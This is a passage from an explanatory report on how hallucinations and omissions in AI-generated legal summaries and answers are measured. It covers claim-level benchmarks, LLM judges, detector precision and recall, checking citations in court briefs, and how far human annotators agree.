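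Gemini's combined checklist score fell by about 10% from the shortest case files to the longest. When Dou and colleagues had models go through the files piece by piece and extract checklist items, recall was on average 28 points higher than in the top models' summaries, so models could find much of the information the summaries lacked. But unlike an extracted list, which can be any length, a summary has to leave things out.

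In 78% of cases, the expert's summary contained facts that fitted none of the checklist's 26 items, such as that the case had closed. These summaries had 6.8 such facts on average. Dou and colleagues scored these facts separately, and the best model, GPT-4.1, had an F1 score of only 17.3%.

Lawsuits share enough structure for a standard checklist, but a deposition can be about almost anything. Farzi and colleagues therefore have a language model build a new checklist for each transcript. The model extracts every self-contained fact, which they call a "nugget", and records the page and line where the supporting testimony starts and ends. An LLM judge then marks each fact as fully present in the summary, partly present or missing.

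Their prototype uses this list in two ways. A lawyer choosing between two summaries sees them side by side. Facts in both are green, facts in only one are blue or yellow, and facts in neither are listed separately. A lawyer correcting one summary sees the missing facts and the statements whose citations give too little support. The lawyer can click a citation to open the testimony and makes all the edits.

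The prototype comes with nine public transcripts from civil cases, averaging about 3,760 lines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the summaries and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku evaluates them. Both models date from 2024. Farzi and colleagues present the prototype as a demonstration. They report no accuracy figures and no trial with lawyers, so it is still unknown whether it finds the errors that matter or saves time.

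If the model overlooks an important answer when it builds the list, the screen won't show that the answer is missing. Farzi and colleagues plan to let users add their own facts and mark some as vital, which would help a lawyer who already knows what to look for. The citation labels could also confuse people. The $10 million "life insurance policy" described earlier is labeled "accurate" and "covered" as well as "insufficient", and someone in a hurry might read only the first two labels.

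### Legal answers scored claim by claim

The most detailed claim-level figures for legal text come from answers to questions, not summaries. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) presents ClaimRAG-LAW, a test with 317 questions. Of these, 149 are in English and concern the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 are in French and concern Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers, and an expert with a doctorate in law checked them.

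The researchers tested eight retrieval-augmented systems, pairing two search methods with four models. BM25 searches for matching keywords, while E5 uses a language model to search for similar meaning. The models were GPT-5, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of GPT-4. Newer models had overtaken all four by December 2026.

*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a general evaluation framework that uses RefChecker to split and label claims, defines hallucination more narrowly than this report does for summaries. It counts a claim as a hallucination only if neither the reference answer nor any of the retrieved passages supports it. If the reference answer supports a claim but the passages do not, *RAGChecker* calls it "self-knowledge", meaning that the model got it right without help from the documents. The Housing Act claim in the deposit summary would count as self-knowledge if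 an expert's answer had also named the Act.

This makes a large difference to some results. With E5 retrieval, 5.6% of GPT-5's claims about the GDPR were hallucinations by this definition, and another 8.6% were self-knowledge. By the source-only standard, both groups were unsupported, for a total of about 14% of its claims.

In August 2026 the same team looked more closely at the results. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, compared the share of claims that were hallucinations with the share of answers that contained at least one. Some of their results were:

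| System | Text | Claims per answer | Claim-level rate | Output-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with BM25 | GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5 with BM25 | Civil code | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with E5 | GDPR | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with BM25 | Civil code | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% |

In the first row, only 1.5% of GPT-5's claims were faulty, but a fifth of its answers were affected, mostly because the answers were long, with an average of 17.9 claims each. Under the formula used earlier to adjust Westlaw's rate for length, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, with *p* = 1.5% and *n* = 17.9, independent errors would affect about 24% of answers, close to the 20.1% that Das and colleagues observed.

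For Llama 3.1 8B with BM25 on the civil code, the same formula predicts that about 70% of answers contain at least one hallucinated claim, far above the observed 45.8%. The most likely reason is that errors cluster in some answers, leaving more of the others with none. This fits the counts for individual answers. Of the 168 answers, 91 had no hallucinated claims, 33 had one, and 44 had between two and five.

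The prediction needs correcting because the formula works better with a pooled rate, and the published claim-level rates appear to be averages of each answer's own rate. Pooling the counts gives 154 hallucinated claims out of roughly 1,020 for Llama (15%) and 51 out of roughly 2,670 for GPT-5 (1.9%). The predicted shares of faulty answers then become 63% and 29%. Variation in answer length lowers them further, but by only two or three percentage points, by a rough calculation from the published spread. Both systems still had fewer faulty answers than independent errors would produce, so errors probably clustered somewhat in GPT-5's answers too.

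One answer may contain several unsupported claims for at least two plausible reasons. If the search returns the wrong passages, every claim in the answer may be unsupported. Splitting the answer into claims can also count one mistake several times, as when a wrong date appears in three claims. In either case, a reader who finds one unsupported claim has reason to be more suspicious of the rest of that answer. The 77 Llama answers with any hallucination averaged two hallucinated claims each, while answers overall averaged about six claims.

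### Questions written by an expert

Because GPT-4 wrote the benchmark questions, Das and colleagues also tested six of the eight systems on 142 questions written by a legal expert, half on each text. They report that the main trends held. Llama 3.1 8B generally remained the weakest model, but GPT-5 with BM25 did much worse on the civil code. The share of its answers with a hallucination rose from 8.3%, the lowest of any system on the benchmark questions, to 33.8%, the same as one of the two Llama systems. GPT-4 with E5 had the lowest rate on the expert's civil code questions, 8.5%.

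On the GDPR, the claim-level hallucination rate for GPT-5 with BM25 rose from 1.5% to 7.2%, while its output-level rate rose only from 20.1% to 22.5%. Its answers had shrunk from an average of 17.9 claims to 5.2. Someone who saw only the output-level rates would miss that each claim had become nearly five times as likely to be a hallucination.

The expert's questions may have been harder. At least 26 of them contained a false premise, compared with 13 in the whole benchmark. One benchmark question of this type has the false premise that the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments to a public registry. A system has to reject the premise to answer correctly, and many systems accepted it.

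### Strict rates that exceed the ordinary ones

The August analysis also reports "strict" rates, which count only contradicted claims. Every contradicted claim is also unsupported, so a strict rate should never be higher than the ordinary one. But on the civil code's benchmark questions, five of the eight systems have a strict claim-level rate above their ordinary rate. GPT-5 with BM25, for example, has a strict rate of 6.1% and an ordinary rate of 1.2%.

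The benchmark paper offers a probable explanation. Its hallucination figures exactly match the ordinary claim-level rates in the August analysis for all eight systems on both texts, so the ordinary rate must use the narrow definition, under which a claim counts as a hallucination only if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports it. The strict rate cannot come from the same metrics, which, as Ru and colleagues acknowledge, do not distinguish contradicted claims from neutral ones.

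If the strict labels came from a comparison with the reference answer alone, a claim could contradict that answer and still have support in a retrieved passage. Such a claim would count towards the strict rate but not the ordinary one. Neither paper confirms that this happened. Until one does, it would be a mistake to subtract one rate from the other to count the merely unsupported claims, or to read a small gap as a sign of many contradictions, as the August analysis does.

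A second problem with the strict rates is that RefChecker was very poor at recognising contradictions. Das and colleagues compared its labels with those of their legal expert, using a 2023 version of GPT-4 as RefChecker's judge. It was fairly good at recognising supported claims, with F1 scores of 79% on the GDPR and 86% on the civil code. But it caught only one of the seven contradicted claims the expert found in the GDPR set, and its precision of 2.6% implies that it labelled about 38 claims as contradictions. On the civil code, it caught 8 of 24 and wrongly labelled about 25 other claims as contradictions.

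Contradictions were rare in this test, which makes high precision difficult, and a newer judge might do much better. But the August analysis uses the strict rates on the expert's questions to conclude that GPT-5 contradicts the evidence less often than GPT-4, and such unreliable labels can't support that conclusion.

### Where legal text defeats the check

The procedure works only if a checker can judge a small claim against a small piece of the source. With legal text, a checker often cannot do this, because the meaning of a sentence can depend on words many pages away.

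Defined terms are the clearest example. Suppose a licence agreement sets a royalty of 5% on "Net Sales", and a definition 30 pages earlier excludes sales to the licensee's sister companies. A summary saying that the licensee pays 5% of its net sales matches the royalty clause almost word for word. A checker who sees only that clause will mark the summary correct, and a reader will take "net sales" in its ordinary sense. The way a system splits documents can make this more likely. Das and colleagues used 600-token passages with a 120-token overlap, so a rule and the definition it relies on could easily end up in different passages.

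Cross-references cause similar trouble. One benchmark question is when an organisation may send personal data outside the European Union without an "adequacy decision" or "appropriate safeguards". Article 49 of the GDPR lists the conditions, but it refers to Articles 45 and 46 for the meaning of those two phrases. A checker with only Article 49 could confirm that a summary had copied the list correctly, but would have to read the other two articles to confirm that a particular transfer needed one of the conditions.

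A claim can mislead by omitting an exception, even when a sentence in the source seems to prove it. Another benchmark question asks for the minimum age at which a child's consent is valid under the GDPR. Article 8 sets the age at 16 for online services offered directly to children, then allows member states to lower it to 13. The first rule seems to support the claim "A child must be at least 16 to consent," but the claim is wrong in any country that has lowered the age. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a paper on general fact-checking, treats this as a separate type of failure, in which evidence looks sufficient but hidden context shows that it isn't. After splitting a claim, its method tests whether a quotation from the evidence supports the full original claim. This recovers context lost in splitting, but it does not find an exception missing from the retrieved evidence.

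The splitting step can also remove the speaker from a claim. Das and colleagues illustrate their triples with the sentence "Article 1 states that the regulation aims to protect natural persons", which becomes (Article 1, aims to protect, natural persons). The triple omits "states that" and the regulation, which is the real subject of "aims". This does no harm with a statute, where the text is the law. But "The tenant alleges that the landlord never protected the deposit" would become (landlord, never protected, deposit). If the court found that the landlord did protect the deposit, a checker would mark the faithful sentence as contradicted. It would be worse for the checker to pass a summary that presents the tenant's allegation as fact, which will happen if it compares the triple with the passage in which the judge sets out her case. A splitter for legal text needs to keep the speaker as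 part of the claim.

Finally, the support for a claim may be spread over several places. "The witness changed her account of the meeting" needs at least two passages of testimony to support it. A method that keeps only the best-matching sentence, as the simplest version of *SummaC* does, cannot combine them. "The witness never mentioned the meeting" is harder to check, because no passage can establish it and the checker has to search the entire transcript. In lawsuits, the evidence may also be spread over several documents. One 2025 case in Dou and colleagues' collection has 14 documents, together about as long as five novels. To check a statement that the parties had settled every claim except the one for legal fees, a checker would need the complaint for the list of claims, the settlement for its terms, and any later order that changed them.

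## Language models as judges, and other automatic detectors

Many of the error rates described so far depend on labels from a language model, and RefChecker's trouble with contradicted claims showed how unreliable those labels can be. Lawyers who buy software that highlights doubtful sentences also need to know how many errors it misses and how many of its warnings are false.

### How an LLM judge works

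An LLM judge is a language model that grades or checks another model's text. A typical request contains the source, the summary or a single claim from it, and a rubric, which is a set of written instructions for reaching a verdict. For the deposit case, the request could contain the whole judgment, the claim that the court found the deposit was never protected, and this rubric:

> Label the claim "supported" if the judgment establishes it, "contradicted" if the judgment shows it to be false, and "not found" otherwise. Do not treat a party's argument as a finding. Quote the sentence you relied on.

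The right verdict is "contradicted", with a quotation of the finding that the landlord protected the deposit 12 days late. Without the second instruction, a model might use the sentence that states the tenant's argument and label the claim "supported". The quotation lets a person check the verdict in a few seconds.

The meaning of a model's verdict depends on the request. A model that is not given the judgment can only assess whether a claim is plausible, and it would probably accept the one about the Housing Act 2004. If the model is asked for a single mark out of ten, the reader cannot tell from the mark which sentence is wrong.

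Enguehard and colleagues (2025) built LeMAJ, an LLM judge for answers to legal questions. It breaks each answer into "legal data points", self-contained pieces of information much like the claims described earlier, and assesses them without an expert's reference answer. Its assessments matched those of lawyers more closely than did those of the other methods they tried, both on their own data and on part of LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. This is good evidence for judging small pieces of an answer separately, although LeMAJ was tested on answers to questions, not summaries.

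### Scoring a detector

Suppose a batch of summaries contains 1,000 claims, 20 of them unsupported. A detector flags 18 of those 20 but also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 supported claims.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Supported claims | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of unsupported claims that the detector flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 18 of 67, or 27%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 41%.

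Ordinary accuracy is misleading here. The detector labels 949 of the 1,000 claims correctly (94.9%), but a detector that never flagged anything would score 98%. *Balanced accuracy* avoids this problem by averaging the share of unsupported claims that the detector flags (90%) and the share of supported claims that it passes (95%). On this measure the detector scores 92.5%, while one that never flags anything scores 50%.

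Precision is low because supported claims are so common that even a 5% false-alarm rate produces more false flags than there are errors to find. If *b* is the share of claims that are unsupported (the base rate), *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, precision is *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). With 200 unsupported claims instead of 20, the same detector would flag 180 of them and 40 supported claims, and its precision would rise to 82%. Many benchmarks contain about as many false statements as true ones, which makes detectors look more precise than they would be on good summaries. The example's 2% base rate is realistic for a good system, since GPT-5 with keyword search had a claim-level hallucination rate of 1.5% on the GDPR benchmark questions.

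A detector with 27% precision can still save a lot of work. A lawyer who checked only the 67 flagged claims would find 18 of the 20 errors and miss the other two, which are among the remaining 933 claims. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those two errors are.

### Detectors that do not read the source

Some detectors look for signs that a model was unsure, so they are useful when there is no source document to check its text against. *SelfCheckGPT*, introduced by Manakul and colleagues in 2023, has a model answer the same question several times and measures how well the answers agree. Answers based on a fact the model has learned should agree, while guesses should vary.

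Like the consistency test that Dahl and colleagues used, it passes a model that repeats the same mistake. *Who Checks the Citations?* took 300 model-written statements of case holdings from that test, each about a different case, looked up all the cases in Westlaw, and could confirm only 42 of the statements. The consistency test had passed 115, so at least 73 of those (63%) were wrong.

Agreement is also an awkward test for summaries. Two sound summaries of the deposit judgment could differ because only one mentions the order on costs. If every version left the order out, their agreement would not reveal the omission.

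*CHECKEMBED* (Besta, Paleari and colleagues, 2024) simplified the comparison. It turns each whole answer into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning, and compares the embeddings in pairs, usually by cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, this is *a*·*b* ÷ (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. As a rule of thumb, Besta and colleagues treat an answer as very likely good if the average similarity is above 0.9 and the scores vary little.

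On 238 model-written biographies, the best version of CheckEmbed had a rank correlation of 0.76 with human ratings of accuracy, compared with 0.74 for the best version of SelfCheckGPT and 0.39 for GPT-4o as an LLM judge.

CheckEmbed did much less well on legal summaries than on scientific descriptions, where it could pick out texts with a single error. Besta and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise legal articles, once without errors and then with one to ten deliberate factual mistakes. CheckEmbed gave the error-free summaries very high scores, but the faulty ones stood out clearly only when they contained more than five mistakes. SelfCheckGPT showed a similar trend, and the LLM judge's scores were widely scattered.

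A likely reason is that one embedding represents the whole summary. Changing "12 days late" to "never" alters a few words in a text that is otherwise about the same landlord, deposit and penalty, so the embedding may barely change. Most readers would want a warning well before a legal summary contained six planted mistakes.

Another approach is to measure the model's uncertainty as it writes. *Detecting and Understanding Hallucinations in Legal Language Models* (Dang, 2025) develops such a measure, LEGAL-score, for questions about commercial contracts. One of its main components is *entropy*, which measures how widely a model spreads probability across possible next tokens. For probabilities *p*, it is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. A model that gives one token a 99% chance and another 1% has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, while one that gives four tokens a 25% chance each has an entropy of 2 bits. LEGAL-score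 also uses entropy over short stretches of text and *perplexity*, which measures how improbable an answer is according to language models, including one trained on legal text.

Dang had models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families answer each question with and without the relevant contract text. Every answer written without the contract counted as hallucinated, even if it was right. In one example, Qwen correctly guessed that the parties were "Alice and Bob", and the answer was still labeled hallucinated. The experiment therefore tests whether the score separates answers written with the contract from those written without it, which is easier to label than whether an answer is true.

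Even on that test, the individual signals were weak. Dang measured them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen grounded one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Entropy over short stretches of text was the best single signal, at about 0.6 for one of the Llama models. Perplexity averaged about 0.45, so hallucinated answers tended to look slightly less surprising than grounded ones.

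The thesis gives two incompatible results for the combined score. The experiments chapter puts its F1 in the mid-0.5s, while the discussion chapter reports about 95%. The lower figure fits the weak individual signals much better. It is also a poor result, because half the answers in the main test set were labelled hallucinated, so flagging every answer would have given an F1 of 0.67. Captions elsewhere in the thesis describe some of its tables as fictional, hypothetical or fabricated, which is another reason not to rely on the 95% figure.

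This kind of signal can miss errors and flag correct text. In one of Dang's examples, a contract capped liability at $1,000,000, but the model wrote $500,000. LEGAL-score did not flag the error, which the model made with high confidence and in wording close to the contract's. In another example, the score flagged a correct paraphrase of an indemnity clause, apparently because the model had low confidence in how to phrase it. Comparing the first answer with the contract would have revealed the error immediately, so it makes sense to use the source when it is available.

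### Korean judgments: false statements and missing ones

*TriBench-Ko* (May 2026) tested whether thirteen models could recognise errors when they had a text to check against. The models judged whether prepared statements were true or false. The benchmark contains 1,414 items based on Korean court decisions in ten areas of law. One person drafted the items, and three attorneys reviewed them and agreed on the final labels.

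The models had four tasks. They assessed a candidate summary of a judgment in the first and a list of relevant precedents in the second. The other two concerned the legal issues in a case and the purpose of a piece of evidence. The researchers built the false statements around particular risks. For hallucination, they inserted plausible content with no basis in the source, such as an invented case number in the correct format. For omission, they removed something legally essential from a correct answer.

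Across the four tasks, the strongest model, gpt-5.4, had a *macro-F1* score of 0.933 on hallucination and 0.533 on omission. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "yes" answers and the F1 for "no" answers. A coin toss would score about 0.5, so even gpt-5.4 was only slightly better than chance at detecting omissions. The average omission score for all 13 models was 0.450. The best was 0.614, from a smaller Korean model, kt-midm-2.0-base, which also tended to answer "no" more often than the others.

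The weakest models answered "yes" to almost every statement. Llama 3.1 8B did so 97% of the time, and A.X-3.1-Light did so every time, which gave it a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%, no better than chance. A.X-3.1-Light also gave the same answer whenever the researchers repeated or reworded a question. A detector based on agreement would therefore have rated it highly, even though it was wrong on 47% of the statements.

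The overall omission scores include the precedent task, where an omission means leaving out a relevant case. That was the hardest combination in the benchmark, with an average score of 0.293. The results for summaries alone are more useful here:

| Error in the candidate summary | Average accuracy, 13 models | Always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 86.3% | 58.2% |
| Added legal opinion | 77.4% | 60.0% |
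| Omission | 60.0% | 58.2% |
| Misapplied statute | 59.4% | 52.0% |

The models judged 55 statements about summaries for hallucination and another 55 for omission. On average, they got about 47 of the hallucination statements right, but only 33 of the omission statements, where giving the same answer every time would have got 32 right. The averages include the models that said "yes" to nearly everything, so the best models may have done better on summaries. Across all four tasks, though, gpt-5.4's balanced accuracy on omissions was only 58%.

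The benchmark's example is a 2002 case in which the Supreme Court of Korea held that a mortgage contract was void because the plaintiff, who had low cognitive functioning, lacked the capacity to make the decision. The Supreme Court rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back. Its judgment explained why appearing in person and signing the contract did not prove that the plaintiff understood it.

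Qwen3.5-9B accepted one candidate summary as correct despite its omissions. The summary correctly reported that the contract was void for lack of capacity, but it left out the lower court's reasoning, the Supreme Court's answer to it, the evidence about the plaintiff's capacity, and a note that the plaintiff's court filing was still valid. A lawyer with a similar client would learn that such a contract can be void, but not how to respond if the bank produces a signature.

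In the same case, A.X-3.1-Light accepted a summary stating that the Supreme Court had upheld the lower court and had reduced capacity to something like a fixed IQ threshold. A.X-3.1-Light accepted everything, so this is not good evidence that a plausible fabrication deceived the model, which is how *TriBench-Ko* presents it. GPT-4o made a more informative mistake by accepting a summary that added an opinion the court had not expressed, namely that it would be better to treat the contract as voidable than as void.

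The models may do poorly on omissions partly because of how the question is worded. The question in the published sample prompts for summaries is whether the summary of the court's main points is "accurate", and a careful person could answer "yes" for a summary that is true but incomplete. If the omission items used the same wording, a rubric listing what a summary must contain might produce much better results. The models also had to answer with a single word, which left them little room to reason first.

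The phrasing of a request can also push a model towards the wrong answer. One sample prompt asks "Isn't the lower court's judgment more persuasive?" before the usual question. Models earned credit only if they answered correctly both with and without such leading language. On items that tested whether they were swayed, gpt-5.4 scored 0.830 and the average was 0.645. A lawyer who asks "This summary looks fine, doesn't it?" may therefore get a less reliable check than one who asks neutrally.

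Irrelevant personal details also affected accuracy. The researchers changed a party's gender, nationality or social position but not the legally important facts. gpt-5.4 was right on 100% of the items with altered social position and 90% of those with altered nationality, but only 65% of those with altered gender.

All these results concern how well models recognize errors that people had prepared. They do not show how often the models would make such errors in their own summaries. A model could fail to notice that someone else's text omits a ruling and still include the ruling when writing its own, or the reverse. Also, by December 2026, OpenAI had replaced gpt-5.4 with stronger models.

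### Planted errors in court briefs

Checking a brief, the written argument a party files in court, is harder in one respect, because the detector first has to find the cases the brief cites. *Who Checks the Citations?*, published in June 2026, tested this on 1,300 short texts. A thousand were excerpts from US federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT to write them. The researchers planted errors in half of them. The other 300 texts were the model-written holdings described above.

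The researchers gave several models access to web search and to CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. GPT-5, working as an agent with a limit of 30 steps per excerpt, found 84.4% of the errors (its recall), but only 40.8% of its flags were right (its precision). Without the tools, its recall was 58.2% and its precision 36.9%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.8 model, had higher precision, 76.1%, and a recall of 62.8%. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was the best at 68.8%. Newer models had replaced both GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 by December 2026.

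The recall figures varied a great deal with the type of error:

| Error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| Case name and reference do not match | 100% | 84% |
| One or two words changed in a quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Content of the case misstated | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 4% |

Page numbers were hard to check partly because many free copies of opinions lack them. Misstated content is the error most like an unsupported claim in a summary, and the best agent missed about one in six of these errors. Most of them were mistakes a model had actually made in the 300 holdings, so they are more realistic than the planted ones.

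Many false alarms came from genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. The test set included 132 of these. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model from 2025, flagged 66% of them as false, apparently because it took a failed search as proof that the case did not exist. GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code about 11%. The stronger agents often looked elsewhere, such as in other court documents that cited the same case. A detector for summaries could make the same mistake when checking a claim such as "the witness never mentioned the meeting" if it searched for "meeting" and the witness had used another word.

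The agents also worked slowly. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps on excerpts that typically contained two citations, and it reached the 30-step limit in 29.5% of the texts. That limit accounted for over a third of the missed errors the researchers examined. The longest brief they collected had more than 1,000 citations.

About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contained an error, far more than in an ordinary brief. Claude Code's results imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 6% of the sound citations, if each flag is counted as one citation. In a brief where 5% of citations were wrong, only about a third of Claude Code's flags would be correct at the same recall and false-alarm rate. The estimate is rough because the agents flagged passages, and one citation can have several passages.

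Some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms turned out to be correct. When the researchers reviewed its flags, they found 17 small errors that seemed to have been in the original briefs. One brief misspelled the Supreme Court case *Plyler v. Doe* as "Plyer v. Doe", and another cited volume 624 instead of 642. The researchers added all 17 to the list of real errors and credited GPT-5 with finding them.

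Unlike the rest, one of the 17 looks like it could be a planted error that had lost its label. A brief quoted "so theoretical and broad" where the court had written "so abstract and sweeping". Lawyers rarely swap in synonyms by accident when they quote, but the researchers planted misquotations by doing exactly that. Either way, the review shows that a detector's measured precision depends on how carefully people have checked the answer key. The researchers reviewed only GPT-5's flags, so genuine errors that only another model found may still count as false alarms.

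### Grading whole judgments

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) gives the harshest assessment of LLM judges in law. It tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model, on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. After a multiple-choice test, each model wrote a judgment on a set of facts under the same time limit as human candidates. The official examining committee marked the judgments and passed none of them.

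Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark written judgments against eight criteria from the committee's official documents. Of the 100 points, 30 were for using the right legal provisions, 30 for analysing the facts, 20 for the structure of the judgment, and the remaining 20 for the wording of the ruling, language and style. GPT-4o's marks often diverged from the committee's.

That is a serious problem for automating exam marking, but it's weak evidence about detecting hallucinations. The comparison with the committee seems to rest on very few texts, since each model sat the written exam once. Marking factual analysis also requires judgment that checking a statement against its source usually does not, and two experienced examiners might disagree on the mark.

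But the same study also found that models can extract simple facts accurately. Karp and colleagues tested them on 101 real cases, with questions such as whether a representative had filed the appeal and whether the other bidders had been told about it. GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on yes-or-no questions of this kind. GPT-4o, whose exam marks diverged from the committee's, was right at least 97% of the time on those two questions. It did less well, with an F1 of 84.6%, at recognising when the parties' own actions had already settled the outcome, for instance because the appellant had withdrawn the allegations.

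*TriBench-Ko* also tested GPT-4o, which scored 0.843 on hallucination and 0.487 on omission. Its performance varied widely with the question, although the languages and materials differed too. It did well when it was given a text and a narrow question, and badly when it had to notice what was missing or grade a whole piece of legal writing. LeMAJ's results fit this pattern. So does the roughly 87% agreement between experts and the LLM judge in *LexAgentHallu*, where the judge used a checklist for each problem.

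Karp and colleagues object that the law needs answers that are "always correct", not "correct on average". No detector described here meets that standard, so a lawyer who relies on one to approve a summary risks accepting errors it missed. The standard matters less if the lawyer uses the detector to decide which passages to check first. An LLM judge given the source and a narrow rubric could help find claims that the source contradicts. Judging by the Korean results, though, it would help little with omissions unless the rubric listed what the summary should contain.

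## How far human checkers agree on what is unsupported

The detector scores in the previous section measure agreement with human labels, which are taken to be correct. If two lawyers would label the same claim differently, a detector can be marked wrong even when its label matches one of theirs. LeMAJ's close match with lawyers' assessments, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing how closely lawyers match each other.

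### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two lawyers check the same 100 claims. Each flags six as unsupported, but only three of the flags fall on the same claims.

| | Lawyer B flags | Lawyer B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A flags | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Lawyer A passes | 3 | 91 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The two lawyers agree on 94% of the claims, but if each had flagged six of the 100 claims at random, they would still have agreed on about 89%, because both would have passed nearly everything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this chance agreement. It is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here *p*ₑ is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887, so kappa is about 0.47. If each lawyer had flagged 50 claims and they had still disagreed on six, kappa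 would have been 0.88.

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also work for more than two people and are interpreted in much the same way. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.93 for the table above. Its supporters prefer it because kappa can fall sharply when one label is rare. But for a lawyer who wants to know whether a colleague would find the same errors, the kappa of 0.47 is the better guide, because the two lawyers flagged nine claims between them and agreed on only three.

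### Lawyers labelling legal text

Few figures exist on how far lawyers agree when they label AI summaries. Akter and colleagues found that only 20% of the studies in their survey used human evaluation to support their methods, and 9% of those used legal experts.

In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this agreement directly. They used DeepSeek V3 to split Italian tax judgments into separate legal issues and summarise each one. Two experts with doctorates in tax law rated 28 of these summaries from 1 to 5 for "correctness", meaning that a summary adds nothing to the source. The experts gave the same score 85.7% of the time, but weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was only about 0.35.

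Piccioli and colleagues attribute the low kappa to lopsided scores, since both experts gave nearly every summary a 4 or 5. They prefer a weighted version of Gwet's measure, which was 0.97. They are right that kappa is unstable here, because it depends on four disagreements. But the 0.97 mostly reflects that both experts rated the summaries highly. With so few low scores, the study can't show whether two tax lawyers would find the same unsupported statement.

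The experts differed more over what a summary should cover. In 20 judgments, one expert found 47 legal issues and the other found only 37 of those. DeepSeek found 28 of them, so its recall was 60% by the first expert's list and 76% by the second's. Its apparent omission rate was therefore 40% or 24%, depending only on which expert's list was used.

Lawyers agreed less in a German study. Steffes, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation*, had five legal professionals compare generated summaries of Federal Court of Justice judgments with the court's own. Each summary received ratings from three of the five. Fleiss' kappa was 0.28 on whether the legal reasoning contained an error and 0.11 on whether the summary contained unnecessary information. The reviewers attributed their disagreement mainly to imprecise wording,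 which one lawyer could read as correct and another as wrong. Some judgments also concerned specialised areas of law that not all the reviewers knew well.

Steffes and colleagues emphasise much higher kappas, between 0.65 and 0.77, for pairs of reviewers across all seven questions. Those figures are high in large part because some questions were easy. The reviewers found almost every summary intelligible and almost none better than the court's own, and pooling such questions raises kappa even without agreement on the hard ones. The question about errors also excluded any content missing from the court's summary, so the 0.28 doesn't measure agreement about additions.

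*Place Matters* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.66 for two annotators who labelled the same 201 model-written statements of law. That is usually considered substantial agreement, but the annotators were checking answers to legal queries against the law, not summaries against a document.

### One label for a whole summary

Checkers may also miss an error because they judge too much text at once. Many general benchmarks give each summary a single label, faithful or unfaithful. Researchers who use them usually assume that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether the labels follow that rule.

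Zhang and colleagues had five language models label every sentence in four benchmarks as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). They then scored each summary by the minimum and by the mean of its sentence labels. The minimum applies the strict rule that one unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, while the mean gives credit for the faithful sentences. If the benchmark labels follow the strict rule and the models are accurate enough, the minimum should correlate better with those labels than the mean does. Zhang and colleagues calculated how accurate the models had to be and confirmed on a hand-labelled sample that they were accurate enough.

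The mean correlated better for all five models on two benchmarks, AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on the other two. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people tend to pass a summary that is mostly right. They simulated this with a rater who passes any summary in which at least half the sentences are faithful. That rater would pass the deposit summary, since the judgment supports two of its four claims.

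The two clearest results, for HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, are weaker than they look. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT rather than people as the annotator of HaluEval. In AggreFact-Other, more than half of the sentences in the hand-labelled sample were fragments or too unclear to label.

A manual review by Zhang and colleagues provides better evidence. It covered summaries labelled "faithful" in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. On the two benchmarks with the weaker correlations, the reviewer judged 10 of 13 flagged sentences unfaithful on one and 5 of 10 on the other. The review page hid the models' verdicts, but the reviewer was asked to label only the flagged sentences and so had reason to suspect them. These summaries made up only 2% and 7% of those labelled faithful on the two benchmarks.

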